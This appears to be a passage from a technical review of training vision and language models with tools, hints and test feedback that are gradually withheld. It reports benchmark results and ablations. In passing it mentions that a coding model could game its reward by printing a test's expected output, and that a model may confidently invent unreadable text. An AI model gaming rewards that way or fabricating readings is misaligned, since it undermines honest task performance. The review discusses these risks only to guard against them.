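When the Countdown policy worked without its calculator, the only feedback on its arithmetic was whether the final answer was right. *Tool-to-Self*, by Jin Cui and colleagues, gives a vision model much more feedback. Whenever the trainer blocks a tool request, the model writes a prediction of the tool's output, and training compares that prediction with the real output. The aim is for the model to answer questions about pictures without running any tools, which makes it faster and easier to deploy.

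The model is Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which the zoom study also used. It has three tools. GOT-OCR 2.0 reads text, DePlot turns a chart into a table, and Grounding DINO finds an object so that the system can crop the picture around it.

### From tool outputs to guesses

Training begins with imitation of 10,000 examples, which teach the model both to request tools and to predict what they return. Reinforcement learning then runs for 600 steps, each with 64 questions and eight attempts at each question. For every request to tool k at step t, the trainer draws at random whether the model gets to see the result:

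- with probability q_k(t), the text continues with the tool's real output
- with probability 1 − q_k(t), the model writes its own prediction of that output and continues from there

Each tool has its own q_k, which falls linearly from 1 to 0 over the first 500 steps. The withholding probability p is 1 − q_k. At step 250, q_k is 0.5, so an attempt with three requests has a one in eight chance of getting three real outputs, a one in eight chance of getting none, and a three in four chance of mixing real outputs with guesses.

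Unlike the calculator's results in the Countdown experiment, a guess is the model's own text, so training can improve it directly. The real tool still runs when the trainer blocks a request, but the model doesn't see the result. The reward is

R = R_ans + β · R_obs

where R_ans scores the final answer, R_obs measures how well the guesses match the real outputs, and β is 0.5. If both scores run from 0 to 1, a correct answer with a guess that matches at 0.8 earns 1.4, and a wrong answer with a perfect guess earns 0.5. The policy can therefore learn something even from a question on which all eight attempts fail, as long as some guesses were better than others. The tool disappears from the policy's input but still contributes to its reward.

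Random draws also make learning noisier, since some attempts at a question get more help than others. When it withholds the original picture, *Reframe* solves this by making the draw before each attempt starts and comparing the attempt only with others that had the same draw. This is difficult with several draws per attempt. Three requests allow eight patterns of granted and blocked calls, so in a group of eight attempts, too few would share a pattern to be compared.

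### A teacher that has seen the output

R_obs is a single score, so it does not show the model which words to change. *On-policy self-distillation* provides a target for every token. Unlike in the teacher-student distillation described earlier, one model is both teacher and student, and it receives extra information when acting as the teacher.

Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distilled Reasoner*, developed the method for mathematics. In one of their examples, the problem is to find the derivative of 3x² + 2x − 5 at x = 2. The student's prompt contains only the problem, while the teacher's also contains a worked solution ending in 14. The student writes an answer. The teacher writes nothing, but at each position in the student's answer it gives a probability for every possible next token. Training then minimises the average over positions n of

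KL( p_T(· | x, r, y_<n) ‖ p_S(· | x, y_<n) )

Here x is the problem, r is the extra information, and y_<n is the student's text so far. p_T and p_S are the teacher's and the student's probabilities, and KL measures how far apart they are, where 0 means they agree. If the teacher gives a token a probability of 0.9 and the student gives it 0.3, the update raises the student's score for that token in proportion to the difference of 0.6. Because the student wrote the text, the corrections address its own mistakes.

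In *Tool-to-Self*, r is the tool's real output. Distillation from the teacher therefore trains the student to reason from that output, while R_obs trains the student to reproduce it. The distillation term has a weight of only 0.05 relative to the reinforcement learning objective.

There is a good reason to keep that weight small. When Yang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distilled RLVR*, trained a model by self-distillation alone, its accuracy peaked within 10 to 20 steps and then declined. It also began to mention a "reference solution" that was not in its prompt. Yang and colleagues trace this to an identity:

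distillation loss = L* + I(Y; R | X)

L* is the part of the loss that the student can remove by learning. I(Y; R | X) is the *mutual information* between the next token and the extra information, given what the student already sees. It measures how much the teacher's prediction depends on something the student lacks, and training cannot reduce it.

Suppose a digit on a label is so blurred that the student can't tell whether it is a 3 or an 8. The teacher has read an enlarged copy and puts all its probability on the right digit. If both digits are equally common, the student's best option is to give each a probability of 0.5, so the loss on that token stays at ln 2 ≈ 0.69. Each training example still pushes the student towards the digit on that label, so it may memorise labels instead of learning to read them.

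Yang and colleagues avoid this by using the verifier's reward to determine whether a token becomes more or less likely, and the teacher only to set the size of the change. Cui and colleagues keep ordinary distillation and rely on the answer reward to counterbalance it.

### Small print the model can and cannot read

A vision model first encodes a picture as a limited number of tokens, which can lose detail. In its tests, *Reframe* gives the full picture at most 5,120 tokens and each enlarged crop at most 1,960. Lettering that covers 1% of the picture therefore gets about 51 tokens in the full view and could get many more in a crop.

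A text-reading tool can give either computation-bound or information-bound help, depending on the picture and on how the model encodes it. For example, a question might ask for the dose printed on a medicine box. If the print is large enough, "60 mg" and "80 mg" produce clearly different tokens, and the model could learn to read the dose itself, so the tool's help is computation-bound. If the print is tiny, the two doses may produce almost the same tokens. The help is then information-bound, even though anyone who enlarges the picture can read the dose.

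Robert and Qader (2026), in *One Symptom, Three Levers*, make much the same distinction in their review of self-distillation. They argue that privileged information is safe if the student can reconstruct it from the information it will have when deployed. In their robotics example, a driving policy with only a camera learned by imitating one that knew the exact layout of the scene. This worked because the layout can be recovered from the camera image.

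Cui and colleagues use a probe to sort questions by whether the evidence a tool would supply can be recovered from the model's encoding of the picture. They focus on *repairable* questions, which the model gets wrong alone but right with the tool's output. The *internalisation rate* is the share of these that the model learns to answer without the tool.

They first measured this rate over four runs of ordinary tool training, with no withholding. It peaked at about 0.19 and ended at 0.14 on computation-bound questions, but was only about 0.02 on information-bound ones, so the distinction predicts quite well what a model can internalise. Even at the peak, though, ordinary tool training left about four fifths of the computation-bound questions unlearned.

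Training with tools also reached a higher peak accuracy than training without them (0.76 compared with 0.72), but its accuracy then declined. The tool's contribution fell from 6.4 points to 3.6, but this is unlikely to be mainly because the model had learned to do the tool's work itself, since the internalisation rate also ended below its peak.

These findings may help explain why training with the zoom tool in *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?* added almost nothing to unaided skill. The test questions were about small details in large pictures, where zooming probably gives mostly information-bound help. With a rate near 0.02, almost nothing would have carried over to unaided work.

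Cui and colleagues removed from the training data the examples that the model could not internalise. This makes sense, since rewarding guesses about illegible print would teach the model to invent text. But it means they tested the method after training on questions chosen to suit it. In use, nobody filters the questions, and the model may guess plausibly at print it can't read and then reason from that guess as if a tool had supplied it.

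### Results on 13 benchmarks

For the always-off baseline, Cui and colleagues trained a tool-free policy with GRPO, using the same imitation-trained starting point, data and settings. The next table gives average scores without tools, in per cent. The averages exclude two of the 13 benchmarks, MME and POPE. The untrained model's averages were calculated from its scores on the individual benchmarks.

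| Benchmarks | Before training | Tool-free training | *Tool-to-Self* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception (6) | 76.9 | 77.7 | 82.1 |
| Reasoning (3) | 63.7 | 63.8 | 66.8 |
| General understanding (2) | 69.0 | 70.8 | 74.0 |
| Average of the three groups | 69.9 | 70.8 | 74.3 |

The *Tool-to-Self* policy beat the tool-free policy on all 13 benchmarks, whereas in the Countdown experiment the annealed and always-off policies had the same unaided pass@1. The *Tool-to-Self* result is the best evidence so far that training with a tool that is gradually withdrawn can make a policy better at unaided work.

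The size of the advantage is less certain. By far the largest gain among the percentage scores was on V*, where the tool-free policy scored 73.3% and the *Tool-to-Self* policy 85.2%. But the untrained model had scored 78.5%, so almost half of the 11.9-point gap comes from the tool-free policy getting worse. V* has only 191 questions, so that decline is about ten questions.

The result on V* also fits the theory poorly. Cui and colleagues say they would expect smaller gains on V* and HR-Bench, another test of fine detail, if the help there is information-bound. Their comparison is with models trained specifically to do without a zoom tool. Compared with the tool-free policy, their policy gained a modest 1.3 and 3.6 points on the two versions of HR-Bench, but it gained more on V* than on any test of charts or documents. Perhaps many V* questions depend more on finding the right object than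 on seeing it in fine detail.

Comparisons with other published models are harder to interpret because the starting models differ. *Imagine-OPD*, from *Thinking Without Images* (2026), uses self-distillation to teach a model what an enlarged view would have shown. It covers only zooming and needs training pictures with the relevant region already marked. On the chart benchmark ChartQA, the *Tool-to-Self* policy scored 12.2 points higher than the 8-billion-parameter version of Imagine-OPD, but Qwen2.5-VL-7B already scored 9.8 points higher than that version before Tool-to-Self training.

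Some models that still use their tools score higher than the *Tool-to-Self* policy on particular tests. Mini-o3 scored 88.2% on V*, and DeepEyesV2 scored 88.2% on OCRBench, a test of reading text in images, where the policy scored 81.2%. These are different models, so the gaps don't show how much the policy would gain from having its own tools back. The main results test the policy only without tools, so they also don't show whether the last 100 training steps, which blocked every tool request, made it worse at using real tool outputs.

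The policy kept requesting tools after step 500, when no request could succeed. The same behavior ruined the always-on Countdown policy, but it does little harm here because the policy answers its own request and continues. Writing the request may even help by stating what to look for. When Cui and colleagues switched the tools off and removed the guidance about them from the prompt, average accuracy fell by about 1.2 points, a relative drop of less than 1.6%. Keeping the guidance avoids this loss.

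The paper also compares the policy with the untrained model on pass@k, up to 256 attempts per question. The policy stayed ahead on the three benchmarks tested, which suggests that training added new skill instead of only making the model give correct answers it could already produce more often. But the comparison does not include the tool-free policy, so it can't show that the new skill came from the tools.

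### How much came from withholding

Cui and colleagues removed or replaced parts of the method one at a time to find out which ones matter. The average score in the table covers the same three groups of benchmarks. The internalisation rate is for computation-bound questions, relative to the tool-free policy.

| Training | Average score | Internalisation rate |
|---|---|---|
| Tool-free | 70.8 | – |
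| Full *Tool-to-Self* | 74.3 | 0.42 |
| No reward for matching the tool | 73.0 | 0.30 |
| No self-distillation | 73.6 | 0.35 |
| Neither of these | 72.1 | 0.16 |
| No practice at guessing in the imitation stage | 71.5 | 0.18 |
| Tools fully on until step 250, then off | 72.5 | 0.27 |
| Tools always on, with a cost per call | 71.9 | 0.13 |
| Distillation from tool outputs, without tool practice | 73.0 | – |

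The row "Neither of these" is the closest to withholding alone. The trainer blocks a growing share of requests and the model has to guess, but it gets no feedback on its guesses beyond the reward for the final answer. This variant averages 1.3 points above the tool-free policy, compared with 3.5 points for the full method. Withholding alone therefore accounts for little more than a third of the gain, though this estimate is uncertain because the table gives a single score for each variant, with no range across training runs.

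With withholding alone, the internalisation rate reached 0.16, hardly more than the 0.14 at the end of ordinary tool training. The difference means little because the figures come from different sets of runs. Adding both kinds of feedback on the guesses raised the rate to 0.42. Blocking the tool gives the model a reason to do the tool's work itself, but it seems to learn that work mainly from feedback on how its guesses compare with the real output.

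The guesses show the same pattern. In the last 100 steps, they scored 0.783 for matching the real outputs under the full method and 0.552 when the model got neither kind of feedback. They were worst, at 0.486, when the imitation stage had taught the model to request tools but not to predict their outputs. The average score was also lower in that case than with withholding alone, so a model apparently needs some ability to guess before blocked requests are useful practice.

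Switching the tools off abruptly at step 250 lowered the score by 1.8 points compared with withdrawing them gradually over 500 steps. If the policy makes requests at a steady rate, both schedules grant the same number, because a probability that falls steadily from 1 to 0 averages one half, so the lower score isn't due to fewer real outputs. The abrupt schedule also left more steps for practice without tools, 350 instead of 100. The gradual schedule may work better because the model can practise replacing one output while still receiving the others. Replacing the linear decline with a smoother curve gave almost the same result, 73.9.

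Penalising each call while leaving the tools available produced the lowest internalisation rate in the table. This supports the earlier doubt about whether Fang and Sun's penalty on interpreter calls led to internalisation.

For the last row, a much larger model, Qwen3-VL-235B, organised the same tools, and the policy learned from the results by distillation without practising with the tools itself. With an equal training budget, the policy scored 73.0, more than withholding alone. It was slightly better than the full method on reasoning (67.2 compared with 66.8) but 3 points worse on general understanding. Training a policy to match good information about the tool's output may therefore matter more than letting it use the tool and then withholding it.

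Cui and colleagues did not report a run that blocked every request from the first step of reinforcement learning while keeping the matching reward and self-distillation. If that policy had also scored about 74, the gradual withdrawal would have been unnecessary. The abrupt schedule's result shows that timing matters when the tools start out available, but not that the model needs real outputs in its input at all.

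### Withholding every picture

Shao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking With Tools, Not With Pixels*, withheld every tool output from the start but did not reward the model for guessing it. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B to imitate 65,000 worked examples of tool use. One version received the resulting picture after each tool request, while the other received a short placeholder text instead, in both training and testing. The table gives average accuracy in per cent over their six main benchmarks, calculated from the separate scores.

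| Policy | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Untrained, answering directly | 73.9 |
| Untrained, with tools | 60.8 |
| Trained and tested with pictures returned | 69.8 |
| Trained and tested with pictures withheld | 71.2 |

The policy that never received a picture did slightly better than the one that did. Shao and colleagues conclude that the benefit of tool training comes from the text of the request, which states where to look and what to look for. That may explain the improvement over the untrained model with tools. But the untrained model did better than both trained policies when it answered the question directly, so tool training had no overall benefit on these benchmarks. A baseline trained on the same questions without tool requests would show whether writing the requests helps.

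During reinforcement learning, the policy that received pictures had stopped using its tools by step 300 and was still not using them at step 800. The policy without pictures settled at a tool-call rate of 75%, but its average accuracy fell to 69.3%, mostly because it did much worse on questions about three-dimensional space.

Withholding a picture can't teach a policy anything if the policy wasn't using the pictures, because a blocked request is then no different from a granted one. *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use* (2026) examined six models on five benchmarks and found that they often called tools without using the output, so a minority of attempts accounted for most of the gain in accuracy. *Tool-to-Self* reduces this problem by building its imitation stage from repairable examples, where the answer is wrong without the tool's output and right with it.

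## Hints and worked examples removed as training proceeds

In mathematics, the help withdrawn during training is often a hint in the prompt, such as the first half of a solution. The model won't receive hints once it is in use, so only its score without them matters, and any method that uses hints has to beat the always-off baseline, which never gives them.

### Problems on which every attempt fails

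Group-based training learns nothing from a problem on which every attempt fails. Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning*, give the chance that a group of G attempts contains both successes and failures. If u is the policy's unaided success rate, the chance is

s(u) = 1 − u^G − (1 − u)^G

With eight attempts and a success rate of 1%, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds is only 0.08, so the problem is useless in 92% of groups. A hint that raises the success rate to 20% raises this chance to 0.83.

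In *POPE*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) gave a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model 32 attempts at each problem in a large training set. The model failed every attempt on more than half of the problems. When easier problems were added to training, the policy improved quickly on those but ended up solving fewer of the hard problems than a policy trained on hard problems alone.

In *QuestA*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2025) explain why a partial solution can help so much. Suppose a solution has two steps, and the policy gets each one right once in 1,000 tries. It then needs about a million attempts to find a complete solution, but only about 1,000 if the prompt contains the first step. Once it has learned the second step, it needs about 1,000 more attempts to find the first step without the hint. The argument holds only if the policy could occasionally have written the hint itself, so it applies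 to computation-bound help but not to information-bound help.

In a hinted attempt, the policy practises finishing a solution that someone else began, so it may not learn to solve the problem from the start. This practice targets J_on, the success rate with help. J_off, the success rate without help, rises only if the skill carries over.

### Half a solution, then a quarter

Li and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model, OpenMath-Nemotron, on problems that a weaker model had solved at most once in eight attempts. The hint was the first half of a written solution for the first 100 training steps and the first quarter for the remaining 1,900. The table gives average percentage accuracy on five sets of competition problems, always without hints.

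| Training | Steps | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 53.14 |
| No hints | 2,000 | 60.44 |
| Half of the solution throughout | 2,000 | 60.26 |
| Half, then a quarter | 1,100 | 61.05 |
| Half, then a quarter | 2,000 | 63.26 |

The policy trained with shrinking hints beat the baseline trained without hints by 2.8 points and scored higher on all five sets. It reached the baseline's final score in just over half the steps. Most of the total improvement, 7.3 of 10.1 points, did not require hints.

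The third row is more surprising, because that policy received half a solution in every attempt for 2,000 steps and still did as well without hints as the policy that never had any. The always-on calculator policy, by contrast, failed almost completely once the calculator was removed.

The best run kept some hints to the end. Li and colleagues tried adding a third stage without hints and saw no improvement, probably because the second stage was already close to training without hints. Before training, the model solved 25% of the problems on all eight attempts when given no hint, 27% when given a quarter of the solution and 68% when given half. A quarter of a solution often only restates the problem or sets up notation, which would explain why it helped so little.

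The choice of problems may have favoured training with hints. Li and colleagues kept problems that the model solved in at most four of eight attempts *with* the hint, then trained the baseline on the same problems without it. Many of these problems must have been nearly impossible for the baseline. A baseline trained on problems of suitable difficulty without hints might have come closer to the hint-trained model's performance.

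### Hinted and unhinted versions side by side

*POPE* comes closest to withholding hints at a constant rate. Its training data contain every hard problem twice, once with a hint and once without, so the probability p of withholding the hint is effectively 0.5 throughout. The hint is the shortest opening of a human-written solution that let the model succeed at least once before this training. Each version of a problem has its own group of attempts, so training never compares attempts made with the hint to attempts made without it.

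Qu and colleagues report that this solved about 10% more of the hard training problems than standard training, measured by pass@16 without hints. On competition benchmarks, pass@1 rose from 48% to 58% at best. The 48% is the untrained model's score, so this comparison does not separate the effect of hints from the effect of training.

They also tested why the skill carries over to unhinted problems. Their usual instruction asks the model to study the partial solution and continue from it, but the model often goes back over earlier steps, which gives it practice at positions it could have reached alone. A policy trained with a modified instruction, to continue without repeating or paraphrasing anything in the hint, did better on hinted problems and worse on unhinted ones. Both policies received the same hints equally often, so how a policy uses help in training can matter as well as how often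 the trainer withholds it.

### Choosing hints the policy could do without

Xia and colleagues try to make hints carry over by training a second model, the *hinter*, to write them. When all eight of the policy's unaided attempts at a problem fail, the hinter reads the problem, one failed attempt and a reference solution, and writes four hints. The policy makes eight attempts with each hint, and the group with the best hint replaces the failed group. If any unaided attempt succeeds, the policy gets no hint for that problem.

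A hint can produce successes simply by doing the hard part. Xia and colleagues contrast a suggestion to factor an expression with a hint that writes out the factors. To tell such hints apart, they define the *hint reliance* of a correct answer τ as

ρ(τ) = log π(τ | problem and hint) − log π(τ | problem)

where π is the probability that the policy gives that answer. Reliance is near zero if the policy would have been about as likely to write the answer without the hint.

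Let v be the success rate with the hint and u the rate without it. The probability of a correct answer is the success rate times that answer's share of all successes. Substituting this into the definition and averaging over the correct hinted answers gives

average ρ = log(v/u) + KL

where KL measures how much the hint changes the mix of correct answers. KL is never negative, so

u ≥ v · e^(−average ρ)

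If the policy succeeds half the time with a hint and the average reliance is 1, it must already succeed at least 18% of the time without it.

This guarantee is limited because it compares one policy with and without a hint at a single moment, and does not show how much training on the hinted answers will raise u. Reliance also can't be low where hints are needed most. If u is 0.01 and v is 0.5, the average reliance is at least log 50, or about 3.9. The only way to lower it is to use a weaker hint.

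The hinter's reward for a valid hint multiplies the two considerations:

reward = s(v) · e^(−r/0.3)

Here s(v) is the chance of a mixed group, and r is the average reliance per token, with negative values counted as zero. The second factor is the *transfer weight*. Dividing by the number of tokens stops long answers from looking more dependent just because they are long, but it also means the bound no longer applies to the result.

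It also lets some bad hints through. One of the paper's example conceptual hints, for a problem about the shorter diagonal of a trapezoid, mentions "a result just above 25". The law of cosines gives exactly 25, so the hint nearly gives away the answer. A leaked number affects only a few tokens of a long solution, which may be why it barely changes the average.

The next table shows average percentage accuracy without hints on six mathematics benchmarks. The external hints come from Scaf-GRPO, an earlier method in which a teacher model writes them.

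| Training | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.8 | 37.8 |
| No hints | 21.9 | 41.1 |
| External hints | 21.5 | 41.0 |
| Hinter without transfer weight | 23.7 | 42.7 |
| Hinter with transfer weight | 24.6 | 44.2 |

The transfer weight added 0.9 points for one model and 1.5 for the other. With it, reliance stayed low during training instead of rising steadily, and the hints became shorter and contained fewer formulas. Xia and colleagues write that external hints worked better than training without hints, but their table shows no gain from those hints on mathematics.

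The size of the gains may be overstated. The method took 3.8 times as long per step as hint-free training for the smaller model and 2.6 times as long for the larger one, so a baseline given the same computing time could have trained for many more steps. Xia and colleagues also reported results from the checkpoint of each policy that scored best in their evaluations, which can inflate the results.

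A policy that never receives hinted prompts cannot come to rely on them. In *Splicing Hints into Reasoning Traces* (Mahdavi, Farhadi and colleagues, 2026), a tutor model with a reference solution monitors a larger model's reasoning. When the reasoning stalls, the tutor cuts it back to the last useful paragraph and inserts a hint in the larger model's style. A 4-billion-parameter student then learns to imitate the finished text, including the hints. Its accuracy on AIME was 64.4%, compared with 60.6% for a student that imitated unedited reasoning. The student learned to prompt itself at difficult points by writing cues that resemble the inserted hints.

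### Removing hints too fast or too slowly

*Teach to Learn* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the most direct comparison of schedules. In its method, when all the policy's attempts at a problem fail, the policy writes four hints from a reference solution and makes eight attempts with each. It also learns from how well the hints worked.

They found that hinted attempts can dominate training, which they call *hinted reward shift*. A problem that the model always fails without hints contributes nothing to training, but with hints it keeps producing a mixture of successes and failures. The training signal from hinted attempts therefore stayed at least as strong as the signal from unaided ones. The weight changes from hinted and unaided attempts were often nearly at right angles, so practice with hints did little to help the model solve problems without them.

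The remedy is to reduce the weight of hinted attempts as the policy improves. At each step, let n be the share of problems on which every unaided attempt fails and m the share with mixed results, both smoothed over recent steps. Hinted attempts then count with weight

β = κ · (n / (n + m))^γ

capped at 1, where κ sets the overall strength and γ how sharply the weight falls. With κ = 1 and γ = 5, the weight is 0.59 when failed problems outnumber mixed ones by nine to one, and 0.03 when the two are equally common. The policy still receives hints for failed problems, but they affect its training less. In the formula for J(p), this is like raising p without changing how often help is available.

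Wang and colleagues compared this with other weightings on Qwen3-8B. The scores are average accuracy on nine mathematics benchmarks without hints, in per cent.

| Weight of hinted attempts | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Before training | 38.02 |
| No hints at all | 47.58 |
| Fixed | 44.96 |
| Linear decay | 48.25 |
| Exponential decay in stages | 51.25 |
| Set by the data, as above | 53.76 |

With a fixed hint weight, the policy finished 2.6 points below the baseline trained without hints, even though Wang and colleagues picked the checkpoint that did best on unhinted validation problems. Linear decay was barely better than no hints, and the data-driven weight beat it by 5.5 points.

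Training suffers if γ makes the weight on hinted attempts fall too quickly or too slowly. If it falls too quickly, the policy loses help before it can learn from most hard problems on its own. If it falls too slowly, hinted attempts keep dominating after unaided ones have become informative. The number of hints had a similar effect in an early test without annealing. Several hints per problem brought faster gains and then a decline, while a single hint brought slower gains that lasted. Under the full method, four hints reached about 51% by step 220, compared with about 44% for one hint.

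Wang and colleagues tried only one linear and one exponential schedule, so these results do not establish that every preset schedule is inferior. A linear decline with a different end point might have done better. But the right end point depends on how quickly the policy learns, which a trainer doesn't know in advance. For much the same reason, *LANG* (2026), which teaches models to reason in languages other than English, adjusts its hints to the difficulty of each language. Its hints start as complete solutions and shrink to nothing along a cosine curve.

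Wang and colleagues also ran their own versions of the two earlier methods. On Qwen3-8B, the shrinking hints of *QuestA* beat hint-free training by 1.5 points, and the trained hinter beat it by 1.9. On two smaller models, the gains were between 0.3 and 0.8 points, which variation between runs could explain. The gains of roughly 3 points in the original papers may therefore be larger than other models and data would show.

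### Worked examples of tool use

A prompt can also contain worked examples that show how to call a tool. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Tool Use in Large Language Models* (Ye, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used such examples to teach models to search the web. Training began with three examples in every prompt, continued with two and ended with none. The search engine remained available in both training and testing, so the scores measure tool use without examples rather than unaided skill.

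Examples in the prompt can teach a model the format of a tool call without an imitation stage like the one that seemed to cause forgetting in the Countdown experiment. On Qwen2.5-7B, the policy answered an average of 49.1% of questions correctly across five question sets, compared with 38.2% for Search-R1, which trains a model to search without worked examples. On mathematics with a code interpreter, the policy performed about as well as ReTool, which begins with imitation.

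A more gradual schedule gave a far worse result. When Ye and colleagues added a one-example stage between two examples and none, accuracy on the trivia set TriviaQA was 20.8% instead of 75.4%, lower than the 40.8% the untrained model scored by answering directly. They suggest that the added stage taught the model to stop searching too early, and over 80% of its attempts did finish within two searches.

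It seems unlikely that one intermediate stage would normally cause a 55-point drop. Each of the two schedules appears to have had only one training run, so the four-stage run could have failed for some other reason. In *Tool-to-Self*, gradual withdrawal did slightly better than abrupt withdrawal. Until someone repeats the four-stage run, it is better evidence that such training can fail than that gradual removal is harmful.

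### Random or scheduled removal

No published study appears to compare removing hints at random with removing them on a schedule. *POPE* used a constant even mixture, while *QuestA* and *Teach to Learn* compared schedules or weightings with one another. *Self-Hinting Language Models Enhance Reinforcement Learning* (Liao, Dong and colleagues, 2026) chooses the strength of each hint at random, with "no hint" as one of the levels, but only for problems on which a first group of attempts gave no signal. Xia and colleagues describe the method as trying progressively stronger hints until one works, so its good scores in their comparison (23.9% and 42.3% on the two models) do not test random withholding either.

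None of the hint experiments produced a collapse like the one with the calculator. Every hint-trained policy with a published hint-free score did better than its starting model. The worst result relative to hint-free training was with fixed weighting, which scored 2.6 points lower. Constant half-solutions and external hints made almost no difference.

The form of the help probably explains much of this. A hint is either in the prompt or not, so the policy can tell from the start whether it has one, and it can't stop partway to ask for one and wait. Even with a hint, the policy has to write the rest of the solution itself, whereas a calculator does the same step in every attempt. Reliance is therefore less of a risk with hints, and the main benefit of withholding them is that more of the training is spent on unaided problems.

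A simple experiment could directly compare random with scheduled removal by training two policies on the same problems. For one, the share of attempts with hints would fall linearly from all to none. For the other, a coin toss before each group of attempts would decide whether to include hints. Both policies would get hints in half of their attempts, so any difference in their scores without hints would come from when the hints were given.

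## Models trained on test results and error messages

A policy receives hints before it starts work and test results after it has finished an attempt. Because test results are about what the policy wrote, they are the closest thing to a verifier's verdict that it can read during an episode. A policy that always gets them might learn to write careless first drafts and rely on the tests to catch mistakes. Experiments so far show little sign of this, probably because the policy always has to write its first draft without feedback.

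### Three tries at a program

In *RLEF* (reinforcement learning with execution feedback), Gehring, Zheng and colleagues (2024) gave two Llama 3.1 models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, up to three tries at competitive programming problems. After each try, the program runs on a few public tests, often just one. If it fails, the model reads the input, the expected output and the program's actual output, then writes a new version. The episode ends when a program passes the public tests or the model runs out of tries. The reward is 1 if the last program passes both the public tests and a set of hidden tests, and −1 if it fails any test. A response without valid code reduces the reward by 0.2.

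The hidden tests are necessary because the feedback contains the expected output of the public test. Without them, a model could earn the reward with a program that prints that output.

In one episode, the model had to find the largest remainder from dividing one number in a given range by another. Its first program printed 13 where the answer was 12. The second tried every divisor and took too long. The third calculated the best divisor directly and passed. The problem statement included the test and its correct output, so the feedback was mostly computation-bound help. A model good enough at tracing its own code could have caught the wrong answer without running the program.

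Gehring and colleagues also trained the same models by ordinary reinforcement learning on single programs, as a baseline in which feedback is always withheld. They tested every policy with and without feedback. The table shows the percentage of the 165 test problems that each policy solved.

| Model and training | Tested without feedback | Tested with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| 8B, untrained | 11.6 | 10.5 |
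| 8B, always off | 9.9 | 10.9 |
| 8B, always on | 9.5 | 16.0 |
| 70B, untrained | 25.9 | 27.5 |
| 70B, always off | 27.3 | 32.9 |
| 70B, always on | 30.3 | 40.1 |

Training with test results clearly taught the models to use them. When both had feedback, the always-on policies beat the always-off ones by 5.1 and 7.2 points. Without feedback, the always-on policy was 0.4 points behind for the smaller model and 3.0 points ahead for the larger one. Neither of these last two gaps is reliable, since both reversed on the 117 validation problems, where the always-on policy was 5.9 points ahead for the smaller model and 2.5 points behind for the larger one.

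The smaller model's score without feedback fell from 11.6% to 9.5% after training with feedback. This is weak evidence of dependence, because the always-off policy, which was trained without test results, lost nearly as much. On two easier sets of programming problems, HumanEval+ and MBPP+, training with feedback changed the no-feedback scores by between −1.3 and +5.4 points, and three of the four changes were gains.

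The scores without feedback are probably slightly too high for every policy, because in that test the policy wrote three independent programs and the one that counted was apparently chosen with the help of the public tests.

### Why the first draft survives

The Countdown policy could call its calculator in the middle of a sum, so it rarely had to do arithmetic itself when the calculator was always available. The models in *RLEF* get test results only after writing a complete program, so every episode starts with an unaided attempt, even when feedback is never withheld (p = 0).

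The incentive to get that attempt right is weaker than in ordinary training, though. Let a be the chance that the first program is correct and b the chance that the policy repairs it after a failure. With two tries, the chance of success is

a + (1 − a) · b

so raising a by one point raises the chance of success by only 1 − b points. If the policy can repair half of its failures, a 10-point improvement in first drafts is worth 5 points. A late success earns as much as an early one in this set-up, so nothing else rewards a good first draft. The incentive seems to have been strong enough anyway. After training, both models gave fewer wrong answers on the first try, although more of their first programs ran out of time.

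### Feedback from the wrong problem

The trained models might have been ignoring the messages and using only the extra tries. To check, Gehring and colleagues replaced the feedback at test time with the output from running an incorrect program for an unrelated problem on that problem's tests.

With useless messages, the models repaired far fewer of their mistakes, so they had evidently been using the content of the messages to decide what to fix. Pass@1 fell, and the drop was larger when the models had more tries. Pass@10 fell only slightly. The models still wrote a series of varied programs, and over ten episodes one of those was about as likely to be right as before. (These results appear in charts without exact numbers.)

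This result does not measure how well the models perform without feedback. A message about a bug in another program can lead the model to look for an error it never made, which may be worse than no message. The models could also still tell when a program had failed, because the episode ended as soon as one passed the real public tests and they were asked for another try only if it hadn't. Ending the episode there also prevented the model from breaking a program that had passed.

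In a run closer to withholding, Gehring and colleagues trained the 8-billion-parameter model with the test results removed from every episode. The model always had to write three programs, even if an earlier one was correct, and between attempts it received only a request to try again. It solved 10.9% of the test problems, compared with 16.0% for the always-on policy and 10.5% for the untrained model. Practice at writing three programs in a row was therefore not enough to produce the always-on policy's gain. But Gehring and colleagues do not say whether this policy had feedback during the test, so the 10.9% could measure either its skill without feedback or its use of messages it had not seen in training.

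More feedback did not reliably help either. When the models could see failures from up to 20 tests, including hidden ones, the smaller model's score fell from 16.0% to 14.4%. The larger model's score rose to 41.2%, but the paper gives its starting score as 38.0% in one place and 40.1% in another.

### A second look at a drawing

The models in *RLEF* are from 2024, and its scores mix first drafts with repairs. *Learning after Execution with Action-Specific Credit* (Tian, Tang and Wu, 2026) reports separate scores for the two, using a newer model, Qwen3-VL-8B. The model looks at a figure and writes a program to reproduce it in TikZ, a language for drawing diagrams. It then sees its drawing beside the target, or an error status if the program did not run, and writes a second version.

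Each program gets a score for how closely its drawing resembles the target, or 0 if it does not run. If the first program scores S₀ and the second S₁, training credits them as follows:

credit for the first program = S₁

credit for the second program = S₁ − S₀

If the first drawing scores 0.5 and the second 0.6, the first program gets a reward of 0.6 and the second gets 0.1, the improvement. If the second program fails to run, it gets −0.5. Crediting the first program with the improvement as well would have directly rewarded careless drafts, because a worse first draft leaves more room to improve.

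Both runs that credited the second program with S₁ alone also went badly. After about 25 steps, the model's second programs started to grow very long, and most of them no longer ran.

For the main comparison, Tian and colleagues took a model already trained without feedback and trained it for 100 more steps, either with or without the second look. The table shows the percentage of programs that ran successfully on 945 new figures.

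| Training | First program | After feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 83.07 | 83.17 |
| 100 more steps, always off | 88.25 | not reported |
| 100 more steps, always on | 92.70 | 92.80 |

The always-on policy beat the always-off baseline by 4.45 points, or 42 figures, when each wrote a single program without feedback. Its drawings also scored higher on all four measures of similarity. By the standard used for the other cases, this is evidence of internalisation from training with feedback in every episode. For comparison, the starting model scored 81.90% in one set of samples and 83.07% in another, a difference of 11 figures from chance alone.

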